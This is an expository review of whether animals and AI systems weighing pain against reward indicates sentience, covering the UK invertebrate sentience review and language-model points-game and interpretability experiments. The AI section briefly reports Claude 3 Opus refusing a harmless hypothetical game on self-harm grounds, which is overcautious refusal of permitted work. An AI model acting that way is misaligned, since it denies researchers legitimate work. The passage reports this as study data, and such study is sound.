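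Some researchers test people's guesses and then analyse only the cases in which the guesses were no better than chance. Pessiglione and colleagues did this and found that people still used more force for the pound. But chance performance on a short test does not prove unawareness. Someone whose true accuracy is 60% has about a 24% probability of identifying 10 or fewer coins out of 20. More guesses reduce this problem. Reuss and colleagues collected 192 per person, and the eight students who scored closest to chance still adjusted their speed and accuracy.

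The evidence on task difficulty is also mixed. In *Task Difficulty Regulates How Conscious and Unconscious Monetary Rewards Boost the Performance of Working Memory*, people compared each item with the one shown either one or two places earlier. Larger unseen rewards improved accuracy only in the easier version, whereas in the 2009 experiment they increased effort only when the task was harder. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because extra effort need not improve accuracy, but they make it hard to say how the effect of unseen rewards depends on the effort a task requires.

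### Learning from unseen cues

In all these experiments, people already knew how to earn the reward, whereas an animal that learns which feeder is hot must discover what its actions lead to. Pessiglione and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) that people can learn from masked cues to press a button when the cue is associated with winning money and to hold back when it is associated with losing money.

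Later attempts to show instrumental learning from masked cues have produced mixed results. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found it only when people were attending to the place where the cue appeared. Skora and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, found no learning without awareness of the cues. When people saw the cues, their hearts slowed after wrong choices but not after right ones. This difference disappeared when the cues were masked. Skora and colleagues suggest that, at least in humans, adjusting behaviour may require consciousness, especially when it involves selecting an action.

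If the same is true of bees, a bee that learns which colour marks a hot feeder must be aware of the colour. That would not show that the heat hurts, because an animal could have conscious vision without conscious pain. To test the role of pain, researchers would have to hide the unpleasantness of the outcome, which masking a cue does not do.

### Pain that gets in the way

Awareness of pain might also make trade-offs worse if, as Simon Brown suggested in his 2022 commentary, pain draws attention away from other needs. Brown and Birch give the example of someone deciding whether to have a medical procedure, who will probably think more clearly if she knows about the problem from a scan than if it is hurting her as she decides.

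Experiments support part of this. Pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at judging whether a letter matches the one shown two letters earlier. The threat of greater pain can increase the disruption. Emotional pictures can make people miss something that appears a few hundred milliseconds later, although any striking picture might do the same.

Doing badly at a tone task is not the same as making a bad trade-off, however. A person who neglects the tones because her hand hurts may have her priorities right. Suppose someone would normally pay up to £10 to avoid a mild shock, and then develops a toothache. The toothache could

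- make her choices more erratic, though she still switches at around £10,
- change her price to £5 or £20,
- occupy her so fully that the price no longer affects her choice.

She has stopped weighing the shock against the money only in the last case. The tone and letter tasks involve no such trade-off, so they cannot distinguish these effects. Brown and Birch also cite evidence that people in pain take more risks and put more value on immediate rewards, which suggests that pain can change how people weigh their options without stopping them from doing so.

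Another reply is that careful deliberation probably evolved late, and animals may have an older way of choosing in which feelings push them directly towards one action. For example, as cold becomes more severe, pain might interrupt feeding more quickly and more reliably. Such an animal would make trade-offs because pain captures its attention.

This reply shows that attention capture is compatible with trade-offs, but not that the capture has to be felt. In the nematode, a stronger barrier also makes retreat more likely, through a circuit of a few neurons. Brown and Birch suggest that perhaps only feelings enable animals such as invertebrates to make these trade-offs, but that is hard to accept unless the nematode has feelings too.

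### Seven mechanisms and how to tell them apart

Brown and Birch's seven possible mechanisms differ in whether experience plays a part and, if so, when:

| Mechanism | What settles the conflict | When the animal feels something relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | the animal considers its feelings along with other information | while choosing |
| Automatic affective competition | several feelings occur at once, and their relative strength determines the action | while choosing |
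| Attention capture | motives compete before becoming conscious, and the winner is felt and drives the action | while choosing |
| Affectively learned habit | a habit that earlier feelings shaped | while learning |
| Unconscious capture | one unfelt state suppresses another | never |
| Unconsciously learned habit | a habit that an unfelt reward signal shaped | never |
| Fixed decision rule | an inherited response to particular inputs | never |

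Brown and Birch acknowledge that the list is incomplete. It omits, for example, a mechanism that compares several unfelt values on a common scale. Such a mechanism could produce the same choices as automatic affective competition, so ruling out the three unconscious mechanisms in the table would not establish sentience.

Giving an animal a demanding second task could help show whether it deliberates over a trade-off or its feelings compete automatically. Deliberation needs time and attention, so if the animal deliberates, the second task should make its choices slower or less consistent. The task should have less effect if the feelings compete automatically.

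Giving a very hungry, slightly thirsty rat a choice between food and water would separate Cabanac's view from Solms's, and would also help test for automatic competition or attention capture. The rat should give up a little food for some water if it feels hunger and thirst together, but not if hunger captures its attention completely.

Comparing felt with remembered heat could also help, if remembered pain captures less attention. Suppose a bee choosing where to land accepts a hot feeder only if its sugar is at least 10 percentage points stronger than a cool feeder's, so remembered heat counts for 10 points. Suppose also that a bee already on an unheated feeder moves to another unheated one only for an improvement of more than 3 points. If felt heat also counts for 10 points, a bee on the hot feeder should stay as long as its sugar is at least 10 − 3 = 7 points stronger. If it instead leaves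 whenever the advantage is below 12 points, felt heat counts for 12 + 3 = 15 points. This difference would fit attention capture, but the bee's withdrawal reflex could also cause it, since only heat that is present can trigger a reflex.

Choices between heat and sugar cannot show whether one state captures attention or suppresses the other unconsciously, because one state suppresses the other in both cases. The wider effects of the dominant state may be more informative. If pain enters something like a global workspace, it should also disrupt an unrelated task, such as telling two colours apart, and affect what the animal later remembers. A local circuit that only stops feeding should do neither. But an unconscious alarm signal could also spread through the brain, so finding these wider effects would rule out only the local circuit.

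A habit trained with a felt reward and one trained with an unfelt reward signal work the same way once formed. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the feeling during training while preserving the reward signal. Former addicts worked for morphine they said they could not feel, which suggests that an unfelt reward can sustain an action, but they may have felt something too faint to report.

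Outcome devaluation and new combinations of drawbacks make it easier to distinguish choices that an animal evaluates afresh from habits and fixed rules. But these tests do not show whether the mechanism behind a choice is conscious. An animal could pass both tests by comparing values without feeling anything, and it would fail a devaluation test if it acted from habit, even a habit it first learned through feelings.

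### Features that strengthen the evidence

Brown and Birch therefore look for features that make the sentient mechanisms more likely. One is that the animal links good and bad to a representation of the world, as bees seem to do and the nematode apparently does not. This excludes the simplest circuits, but a brain could represent a feeder as harmful without feeling anything.

Another feature is the integration of information from several senses or from different times. Experiments on people provide some support for this one. In a study by Zedelius, Veling and Aarts, people had to see a coin consciously to combine its value with earlier information about whether they could win it. Mason and Lavery describe a similar limit in people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex. These people can open their fingers to the right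 width to grasp an object there, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it appears. Unconscious information may therefore be harder to hold and combine, although people can learn some associations across a delay without awareness.

Brown and Birch also give more weight to trade-offs that interact with attention and memory. For example, pain might draw an animal's attention away from food, changing what it remembers about the food and so its later choices. They suggest testing for effects on attention by seeing whether an animal does worse at a demanding task. The results would be easier to interpret if other experiments had already shown how well the animal normally stays focused.

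The last feature is a fast, central way of choosing that takes over from slower or less central ones as a stimulus gets stronger. A fast response to an intense stimulus must also involve the whole animal and remain flexible to count as evidence, because a harmful stimulus to the foot quickly stops scratching even in a dog whose spinal cord has been cut off from its brain. A burned rat that abandons its food and takes a new route to safety would be better evidence than one that only pulls its paw away.

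Brown and Birch judge that the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, while those in nematodes have none. They regard the trade-offs in the first group as some evidence of sentience, but far from conclusive. Researchers also do not know whether species that make trade-offs tend to pass other proposed tests, such as reversal learning, in which an animal must adjust when the experimenter swaps which of two cues leads to a reward. If the same species repeatedly passed several such tests, that would suggest a shared capacity, but researchers would still need evidence from people to connect that capacity with experience.

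## How reviews of animal sentience apply the criterion

Governments have to decide which animals a welfare law should cover before experiments have separated all these mechanisms, so their scientific advisers use lists of criteria. Early lists did not mention trade-offs. In 1991 Smith and Boyd published seven criteria from a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics, and an animal could meet all seven without weighing pain against anything else. Most concerned receptors, brain structures and painkillers. The two about behaviour were that an animal tries to avoid damage much as a human would, and that it becomes unwilling to go through a painful procedure again.

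A longer list by Lynne Sneddon and colleagues in 2014 included whether an animal will give something up to get a painkiller. Trade-offs then became the fifth of eight criteria in a report for the UK government on cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). In that report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) thought Smith and Boyd's behavioural criteria were too easy to satisfy. For example, a simple withdrawal reflex could meet the first.

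*Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same team, traces the fifth criterion to Cabanac's idea of pleasure as a common currency and to Balasko and Cabanac's experiments. The hermit crab experiments then extended the idea from pleasure to pain.

### What the wording requires

The first of the criterion's two sentences requires an animal to weigh the negative value of a harmful or threatening stimulus against the value of an opportunity for reward, "leading to flexible decision-making". This limits the criterion to conflicts between a threat and a reward, so a rat choosing between food and water would not qualify. Strictly, a shore crab that risks a shock to escape bright light would not qualify either, because it is choosing between two unpleasant things.

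Birch and colleagues call an animal flexible if it can respond adaptively to the same harmful stimulus in different ways, depending on its situation, even if it doesn't plan or reflect. They acknowledge that even sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, show some flexibility of this kind, since the presence of another anemone can inhibit their reflexes.

The second sentence therefore sets a threshold: "Enough flexibility must be shown to indicate centralized, integrative processing". The authors want behaviour too sophisticated to be the inhibition of a reflex by another stimulus, but they give no measure of how much flexibility is enough. An experimenter could count how many levels of reward change an animal's response, or test whether its exchange rate shifts with hunger, but the criterion specifies neither. Reviewers also have to judge what a simple circuit could do, and, as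 Brembs predicts, that judgement may change as neurobiologists map more circuits.

The last phrase of the sentence is the most demanding, because it requires the processing to involve "an evaluative common currency". In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) reworded this as a common measure of value. Under either wording, the animal must compare harm and reward on one scale. This requirement commits the criterion to a particular view of what sentience is for, since Solms denies that needs can be combined on one scale. Crump and colleagues nevertheless write that their behavioural criteria fit all plausible views of what sentience is for, without committing to any of them.

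### Grades and verdicts

Birch and colleagues graded their confidence that each group of animals satisfies each criterion. "Very high" means that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. "High" means that the evidence convinced them but some doubt remains, and "medium" means that they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" and "very low" mean that there is little or no good evidence either way, so these grades don't imply that the animals probably fail the criterion.

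They then counted the criteria graded high or very high. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence, and two to some evidence. With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely". They call the scheme a rule of thumb and don't weight the criteria numerically, because any weights would be partly arbitrary.

| Group | Grade on trade-offs | Main evidence considered | Criteria graded high or very high |
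|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | medium | stopped attacking prey that stung them | 7 |
| Cuttlefish | medium | fled less readily when hungry | 4 |
| Squid | medium | fled sooner after an injury | 4 |
| Nautiluses | low | none | 1 |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | medium | shell type and odour affected responses to shock | 3 |
| True crabs | low | none | 5 |
| Crayfish and clawed lobsters | low | stressed crayfish avoided light | 3 |
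| Spiny lobsters and shrimps | low | none | 1 or 2 |

No group was graded high on trade-offs, so the criterion did not contribute to any of the overall verdicts. True crabs had the strongest case among decapods, although no trade-off experiment supported it. But one good experiment could have given cuttlefish and squid a fifth high grade, which would have moved them from substantial to strong evidence.

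### The studies behind the grades

Hermit crabs were the only animals in the report that researchers had directly tested for trade-offs, and Birch and colleagues found weaknesses in the results. The difference between the voltages at which crabs left good and poor shells had a P value of 0.0465 on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The more common two-tailed test would have given 0.093, which researchers would not normally consider significant. When every shock was 8 V, 8 of 22 crabs left poor shells and 4 of 33 left good ones, a difference that was only just significant. The two types of shell also differ in shape, and Magee and Elwood pointed out that the wires might have touched the crab more closely in the poorer shells. If so, those crabs received a stronger shock and may have left for that reason alone.

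The effect of odour on whether crabs left their shells was statistically more convincing. But the reviewers settled on medium confidence because odour did not affect the voltage at which crabs left, and because a strong smell of mussel, a possible food, also kept crabs in their shells.

Reviewers found no experiment that directly tested for a trade-off in cephalopods. In one study, nine young cuttlefish watched a video of prey while low-frequency pulses imitated an attacking predator. After a day without food, it took a stronger pulse to make them flee, but only at the lowest of three frequencies. This may have been a trade-off, or hunger may have made them worse at detecting the threat, as it does in nematodes.

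In the octopus study, 12 animals attacked hermit crabs that carried stinging anemones on their shells. Most attacked several times over a few hours before giving up, and they kept away a day later. The researchers did not test whether the octopuses would tolerate more stings for better prey. The squid that fled sooner after an injury may have valued escape more, or the injury may have made their senses more responsive to any threat.

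The crayfish study was much larger, with 267 animals. Crayfish stressed by an electric field avoided the lit arms of a maze, and an anti-anxiety drug made them willing to enter again. Follow-up experiments confirmed the effect of stress. Birch and colleagues gave this little weight as evidence of a trade-off, because stress might only increase sensitivity to threat. They raised much the same doubt about the nine cuttlefish, yet graded cuttlefish medium and crayfish low. Unlike the crayfish, the cuttlefish had prey in view and so had a reward to give up. Even so, "low" would fit the report's definitions better for cephalopods, since the main problem was a lack of relevant experiments.

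### Later reviews

The team's updated review covers cephalopod evidence up to 2024. Schnell, Browning and colleagues, in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, require more than a change in one behaviour when a competing motivation is present. The response should keep changing as the strengths of the motivations change. They add several octopus studies, but none meets this standard:

- Octopuses took longer to attack a crab when an unfamiliar object was next to it.
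- Octopuses that had learned to approach a coloured ball for a reward came to avoid it once touching it brought a mild shock.
- Octopuses that attacked more readily beside an unfamiliar object were also more likely to open a puzzle box with a crab inside.

Animals could have evolved a general wariness of new things, so an unfamiliar object is not necessarily a novel deterrent. The ball experiment shows that octopuses learn from shocks, but it does not measure how much shock they would accept for a larger reward.

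Schnell and colleagues found no trade-off experiment with appropriate controls and kept the grade for octopuses, cuttlefish and squid on this criterion at medium. They raised cuttlefish and squid from low to high on the fourth criterion, which concerns the effects of anaesthetics and painkillers, because of new experiments with these drugs. They lowered octopuses from high to medium on the eighth, which requires an injured animal to value pain relief, because the main experiment lacked a control group.

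Octopuses now have six high grades, which would be strong rather than very strong evidence on the 2021 scale. The review's abstract still gives seven and describes the evidence as very strong, but its discussion gives six. If six is correct, trade-offs could change the octopus verdict for the first time, because a high grade on them would bring the total back to seven.

In a 2022 review, Matilda Gibbons, Andrew Crump and others also applied the framework to insects. Where nobody had studied a criterion, they wrote "no research found" instead of "very low confidence", a label that readers could mistake for a negative result. According to Crump and colleagues, none of the team's reviews had found a case in which the evidence leaned towards an animal failing a criterion. They suggest that possible reasons include that journals are reluctant to publish negative results and that the animals are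 in fact sentient.

### The gap between wording and evidence

The studies behind the medium grades mostly show that an animal's response to something harmful or threatening varied with something else, such as hunger, an odour or an earlier injury. None measured an exchange rate, so none could show one changing. Nor did any present a harm or threat for which the animal had no ready response. Novelty is part of why Crump and colleagues expect sentience to matter. They suggest that a common currency would let an animal make beneficial trade-offs "in novel situations", but the criterion does not mention novelty.

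The odour experiment does not fit the first sentence of the criterion, because a crab that stays in its shell to avoid a predator is weighing one threat against another. Birch and colleagues discounted an experiment in which cuttlefish froze when a predator approached, partly because the experiment involved no reward, but they did not raise this objection to the hermit crab experiment. Barr and Elwood's later experiment on shore crabs could supply the missing evidence for true crabs, but only if a reviewer counts escape from bright light as a reward.

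Birch and colleagues suggest a better test, which would offer a better reward while keeping hunger, the threat and the strength of the food signal constant. If the animal then tolerated more threat, the change could not be due to a stronger smell of food or to hunger reducing its detection of the threat, which are the simplest explanations of the nematode's behaviour. But an animal that gives fixed weights to reward and threat would also pass, because a better reward can change its choice without changing the rate at which it trades one for the other. Even this experiment would therefore test only whether an animal weighs reward against threat, and not whether it can change the weights.

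The requirement for a common currency is even harder to meet. Crump and colleagues agree that the hermit crab results also fit Simon Brown's account, in which pain works by capturing attention. They reply that on both accounts the crab's response is more than a reflex and involves central integration. This is a reasonable defence of trade-offs as evidence, but it means accepting that the experiments do not establish the common currency their own criterion requires.

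### Criticisms of the framework

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine used the nematode *C. elegans* to question the grading scheme. She argued that the worm satisfies three criteria, which would count as substantial evidence of sentience, but she thinks it unlikely to be sentient because it fails others. Kristin Andrews instead took the criteria it meets as a reason to think it may be sentient. Crump and colleagues reply that anyone may depart from the scheme's default verdict by giving a reason, and that Irvine has given one. Allowing such departures makes the scheme more sensible but leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

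Irvine also maps how the criteria depend on one another and argues that some provide most of the evidence. Dependence matters because the scheme counts how many criteria an animal meets. Suppose meeting either of two criteria alone would triple the odds that an animal is sentient. Meeting both would multiply the odds by nine if the criteria are independent, but only by three if every animal that meets the first also meets the second.

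The trade-off criterion overlaps heavily with the first three, which are nociceptors, integrative brain regions and a connection between the two. An animal that centrally weighs a harmful stimulus against food would normally need all three. One convincing experiment could therefore support high grades on four criteria, enough for "substantial evidence". Crump and colleagues accept that the criteria overlap but prefer a long list, because researchers may have tested a neglected species on only a few of them.

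Comstock (2022) worries that the grades overstate the case for one group of shrimps that researchers have barely studied. He argues that the studies cited for their high nociceptor grade do not support it. Elwood worries that scientists may be less willing to try new methods that match none of the eight criteria. Crump and colleagues answer that they designed the framework to organise existing evidence and would add to it if someone found a better indicator.

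### Precaution

Birch and colleagues do not claim that meeting the criteria proves sentience. They argue that certainty is too much to ask when animals may be suffering severely, and they cite a British precedent. In 1992 the chairman of the committee that advised on animal experiments wrote that the evidence did not show with any certainty that cephalopods can suffer, but recommended giving the common octopus the benefit of the doubt. The law on animal experiments covered the species from 1993.

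The 2021 report similarly led the UK government to announce that it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all decapods and cephalopods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The bill became law in 2022. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, an article by the report's authors, describes the evidence as strong for both groups, although only octopuses and true crabs had reached that level on the report's own scale. Birch and colleagues had recommended protecting the rest as well, because lawmakers already generalise from laboratory rats to untested mammals.

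Precaution can justify acting when sentience is only fairly probable, but it does not make a behaviour evidence of sentience. Crump and colleagues accept this, and say that meeting their criteria makes sentience more probable and is not merely compatible with it.

Marian Dawkins objected that many complex processes occur without sentience, so animals might behave as people do when acting unconsciously. Crump and colleagues replied that they had found no evidence of people unconsciously trading off a risk of injury against a reward. If people cannot make such trade-offs unconsciously, that would be a good reason to treat trade-offs as a sign of sentience. But Birch, who co-wrote that reply, later acknowledged with Simon Brown that it is unclear whether anyone has investigated this.

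## Applying the criterion to AI systems

Trade-offs play a smaller part in assessments of AI systems than in reviews of animal sentience. Butlin and colleagues list 14 indicators of consciousness for AI, including one for agency, AE-1. A system has AE-1 if it learns from feedback and selects outputs "so as to pursue goals". The definition mentions competing goals only in the clause that follows, "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals".

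The word "especially" in AE-1 means that flexibility strengthens the indicator but is not required. A chess program that has learned from its wins and losses could satisfy the first half of AE-1 even though it pursues a single goal. Butlin and colleagues think that existing systems arguably already do. A system that also balanced competing goals would be a stronger case of the same indicator. This fits their use of the list, since they hold that a system with more of the indicators is more likely to be conscious. A later journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), likewise uses indicators to inform how confident we should be that a particular system is conscious.

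### The four marks in a machine

AE-1 does not define "flexible", so it leaves open which of the four marks would count. Graded balancing costs a programmer almost nothing. Suppose a program can earn a reward worth k by accepting a penalty p, to which it gives the weight w. It accepts with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k − wp)/T)).

If k is 5 and w and T are both 1, the program accepts 73% of the time when the penalty is 4, 50% when it is 5 and 27% when it is 6. Language models use a similar formula to turn their scores for possible next words into probabilities, and the user can often set T, which is called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the same program almost always accepts a penalty of 4 and almost never accepts one of 6. A user can therefore make the switch from accepting to refusing gradual or abrupt without changing the underlying trade-off.

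Sensitivity to internal state is nearly as easy to implement. A delivery robot could give more weight to recharging as its battery runs down, which takes one extra multiplication. The battery's charge is at least a state of the robot itself, and the robot needs it to keep operating. Telling a language model that it is hungry, by contrast, only adds a sentence to its input.

New deterrents are more informative, and in one respect they are easier to arrange for machines than for animals, because a developer can in principle search a system's training data, but nobody can look up every danger that a crab's ancestors met. However, the text used to train language models describes so many things that deter people that a new one is hard to find. An agent trained in a virtual world would be a better subject, because it could learn about two hazards separately and then meet them together, like the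 rat that meets a cold tunnel and a heavy door together for the first time.

A language model's answer depends on the whole prompt, so some dependence on context is guaranteed. A useful test would check that the choice changes with circumstances that matter and stays the same when only the wording changes. For example, a robot with a low battery should give less weight to saving power if there is a charger at its destination, but the colour of the charger should make no difference.

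### The points game

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the animal experiments to language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* Co-author Jonathan Birch had also helped write the UK criterion. The team gave nine models the goal of getting as many points as possible and asked them to choose 1, 2 or 3, which was also the number of points they would receive. When the choice had no other consequences, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

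In one version of the game, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers described its intensity either with a number from 1 to 10 or with one of eight phrases from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the other version, choosing 2 brought pleasure, on similar scales. They ran each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1, and counted a result as a trade-off if most answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Four models made at least one such switch:

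| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | switched | switched, but returned to 3 at "excruciating" | switched | switched |
| GPT-4o | switched | graded, no clear switch | switched | switched, but split evenly at "exhilarating" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | switched | switched | kept to points | kept to points |
| GPT-4o mini | mostly avoided pain at every level | avoided pain at every level | graded, no clear switch | switched |
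| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | avoided pain at every level | avoided pain at every level | kept to points | kept to points |

Keeling and colleagues placed the threshold where a fitted curve gave a 50% chance of choosing 3. The slope of each curve shows how sharply the model switched. For a logistic curve with slope β, the chance falls from 90% to 10% over 4.4/|β| steps of the scale. On the numerical pain scale, this drop took 1.6 steps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.7 for GPT-4o, 3.0 for Command R+ and 5.1 for Llama 3.1-405b, which shifted gradually without a clear switch.

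Keeling and colleagues describe Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 as giving absolute priority to avoiding pain, but the models never had to give up more than one point to avoid it, the difference between choosing 3 and choosing 2. A model that gave up one point to avoid extremely mild pain might not give up ten. Because the difference was fixed, the experiment also could not show whether a model's threshold moves when more points are at stake, which is the better test of weighing. The game tested only graded balancing, not the other three marks. All nine models have since been superseded, so their thresholds are of little use for judging current systems.

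### Explanations other than weighing

Some answers suggest that the models reacted to the wording rather than to the intensities the researchers intended. Command R+ chose pleasure more often when it was "extremely mild" than when it was "mild". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues think the models misunderstood how the phrases ranked in intensity.

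Claude 3 Opus also chose option 1 in 12% to 16% of runs when option 2 would have brought pleasure of intensity 8 to 10. Option 1 gave fewer points than option 2 and no pleasure, so no positive weights on points and pleasure could make option 1 the better choice.

Safety training could explain many of the fixed priorities. Developers train models to avoid encouraging harm, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused on the grounds that it would not engage with self-harm, even hypothetically. Training to be helpful could explain why some models kept to the user's goal of collecting points. Keeling and colleagues point out that a model might still represent degrees of pain while its training keeps them from affecting its choice.

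More basically, the game contains no pain. Cabanac's rats felt the cold when they entered a cold tunnel, but the model only produces a digit, and nothing follows. It also gets no feedback within the game, so the experiment does not test the learning that AE-1 requires. In an animal, a trade-off between heat and sugar suggests that the brain integrates different senses, but this inference does not apply to the model because all its information arrives as text.

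The models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people tolerate mild pain for a good reason and avoid severe pain. A model that predicts what a person would choose will make human-like trade-offs whether or not it feels anything, so the behaviour is very weak evidence of sentience. For this reason, Butlin and colleagues consider behavioural tests unreliable for AI and prefer to examine how a system works. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of mimicry.

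Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) discuss the principle that we should apply the same behavioural tests to aliens and robots, and attribute consciousness to both to the extent that they perform alike. Mimicry is a good reason to treat the two differently. We can already explain a language model's trade-offs as mimicry of ours, but aliens who had never encountered humans could not have copied us, so we would need another explanation for their trade-offs.

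The person who writes the prompt can also set how much pain a model should accept for a point. If a user adds that a point is worth up to 7 units of pain, a model that follows instructions well should switch at about 7. Keeling and colleagues expect thresholds to shift with the wording, and they do not take this as evidence that a model lacks detailed representations of pain and pleasure. That seems fair, but the threshold then depends on both the model and the prompt. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines such influences directly by giving models encouraging, discouraging and other framings and comparing their reported motivation with their choices, effort and performance.

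*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) replaces the stakes of pain and pleasure with things that might plausibly harm or please a model, such as deletion or time to use as it likes. This avoids phrases like "extremely mild". But people have written many stories about machines that fear being switched off, so a model could still be imitating those stories.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines verbal and behavioural tests, some of them based on trade-offs. Agreement between the two would be some evidence that a model's stated preferences are more than empty words. It would be weaker evidence of welfare, because that inference also assumes that satisfying a preference is good for the system that has it.

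### Looking inside a model

Keeling and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows enough about how large language models process information to dismiss their trade-offs as evidence on the grounds that the models work so differently from us. They suggest that research on a model's internal workings could play the role that neurophysiology plays for animals.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, tried this with Gemma-2-9B-it, a model whose internal states researchers can read and change. When option 3 carried pain, the model almost always avoided it, which looks more like a priority than a trade-off. Yet Bianco and Shiller could estimate the stated intensity from the model's internal states, and their best estimates accounted for 81% of the variation in numerical pain and 87% in numerical pleasure. This resembles a possibility Keeling and colleagues had raised, that a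 model represents degrees of pain that do not show in its choices. But the prompt contained the number, so the model's internal states may only reflect the number it had read.

Bianco and Shiller could also separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, even in the earliest layers of the network. But a simple classifier could probably have separated the prompts under any labelling, because there were only 36 different prompts (ten numbers and eight phrases for each feeling) and each internal state consists of thousands of values. The researchers also fitted and scored the classifier on the same prompts, which made perfect separation easier. A comparison program that only counted words scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is puzzlingly low, because the words "pain" and "pleasure" are enough to tell the prompts apart.

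It matters more whether the model uses this information when it chooses. Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average internal state for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts, and pushed the model's state along the resulting direction. Counting only answers 2 and 3, the model's average scores correspond to a 78% chance of choosing 2. The largest push towards pleasure raised this to about 90%, and the largest push towards pain lowered it to about 42%. Small pushes had almost no effect, and in one layer the effect was reversed.

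The opposite test gave weaker results. If the choice depended on this part of the model's state, replacing the state with the average for pain or pleasure should have changed the choice, but it had no effect in the layer tested. Removing the pleasure–pain direction lowered the chance of choosing 2 only from about 78% to 75%. The model may carry the relevant information elsewhere, since its later layers can still draw on earlier words in the prompt.

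The direction may also partly represent the difference between the digits 2 and 3, because pleasure always went with option 2 and pain with option 3. Pushing the model along the direction would then make it favour option 2 for reasons unrelated to pleasure. Attaching pleasure to option 3 and pain to option 2 in half of the prompts would separate the two explanations.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a model could press buttons that actually alter the internal states thought to encode good or bad feelings. The model would not know beforehand what each button did, and after each press it could repeat its choice or try another button. If the altered states motivate the model, it should return to buttons that produced a positive state more often than to buttons that produced a negative state or had no effect. The experimenter would have the model choose without producing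 any other text, so that it could not infer its state from its own writing.

This "painkiller test" avoids the objection that nothing happens after the choice, and it requires the model to learn from feedback. However, a positive state might just make the model more likely to repeat its last action. The experimenter could check this by ending the alteration before the model chooses again, as long as the model still remembers which button it pressed and what followed.

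The test would become a trade-off if the model had to give up points to press a button. Suppose a model gives up at most 2 points for the positive button when it is in a neutral state, but up to 6 after the experimenter has put it in a negative state. The number of points it gives up would then depend on a state that nobody had described to it in words, and the change would be hard to attribute to human writing about pain.

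### Trade-offs in the Digital Consciousness Model

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines many kinds of evidence in one statistical model. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, including motivational trade-offs. The indicators provide evidence for 20 broader features. Thirteen theories and informal viewpoints, called stances, determine how much each feature counts.

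Agency and flexibility are separate features here, whereas AE-1 combines them. The definition of flexibility covers adapting to new situations and to context, but omits graded balancing and internal state. Only two of the 13 stances give flexibility any weight, one based on similarity to human information processing and the other on similarity to living organisms. For the first, the model assumes that about three-quarters of systems without consciousness would be flexible, so finding flexibility raises the odds of consciousness only a little.

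The "simple valence" stance is the closest to the argument from trade-offs, and it cites motivational trade-offs as a sign of consciousness. Its relevant features include agency but not flexibility. It gives more weight to evaluative cognition, the capacity to judge things as good or bad or to rank preferences consistently. In the model, finding a feature with that weight multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7, and finding it absent multiplies them by about 0.3.

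With a starting probability of one in six, the evidence made consciousness in 2024 language models more likely under four stances, including simple valence. Across all the stances, the evidence multiplied the odds of consciousness by 0.43, compared with 4.6 for chickens. Shiller and colleagues explain that simple valence deliberately takes apparent signs of good and bad feelings at face value, even though designers can build systems that only seem to have such feelings. The favourable result under simple valence therefore assumes that the signs are not mimicry.

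The trade-off indicator also overlaps with others, such as the one for delaying gratification, because one of the examples in its survey question is accepting a short-term loss for a longer-term benefit. The statistical model treats such indicators as independent given the broader feature, and Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that this risks counting the same evidence twice. They also note that whether an expert says a language model "prefers" anything depends partly on the expert's theory of preferences. The same is true of "competing motivations" in the trade-off question, so experts who think that language models have no motivations may answer no, regardless of how the models play the points game.
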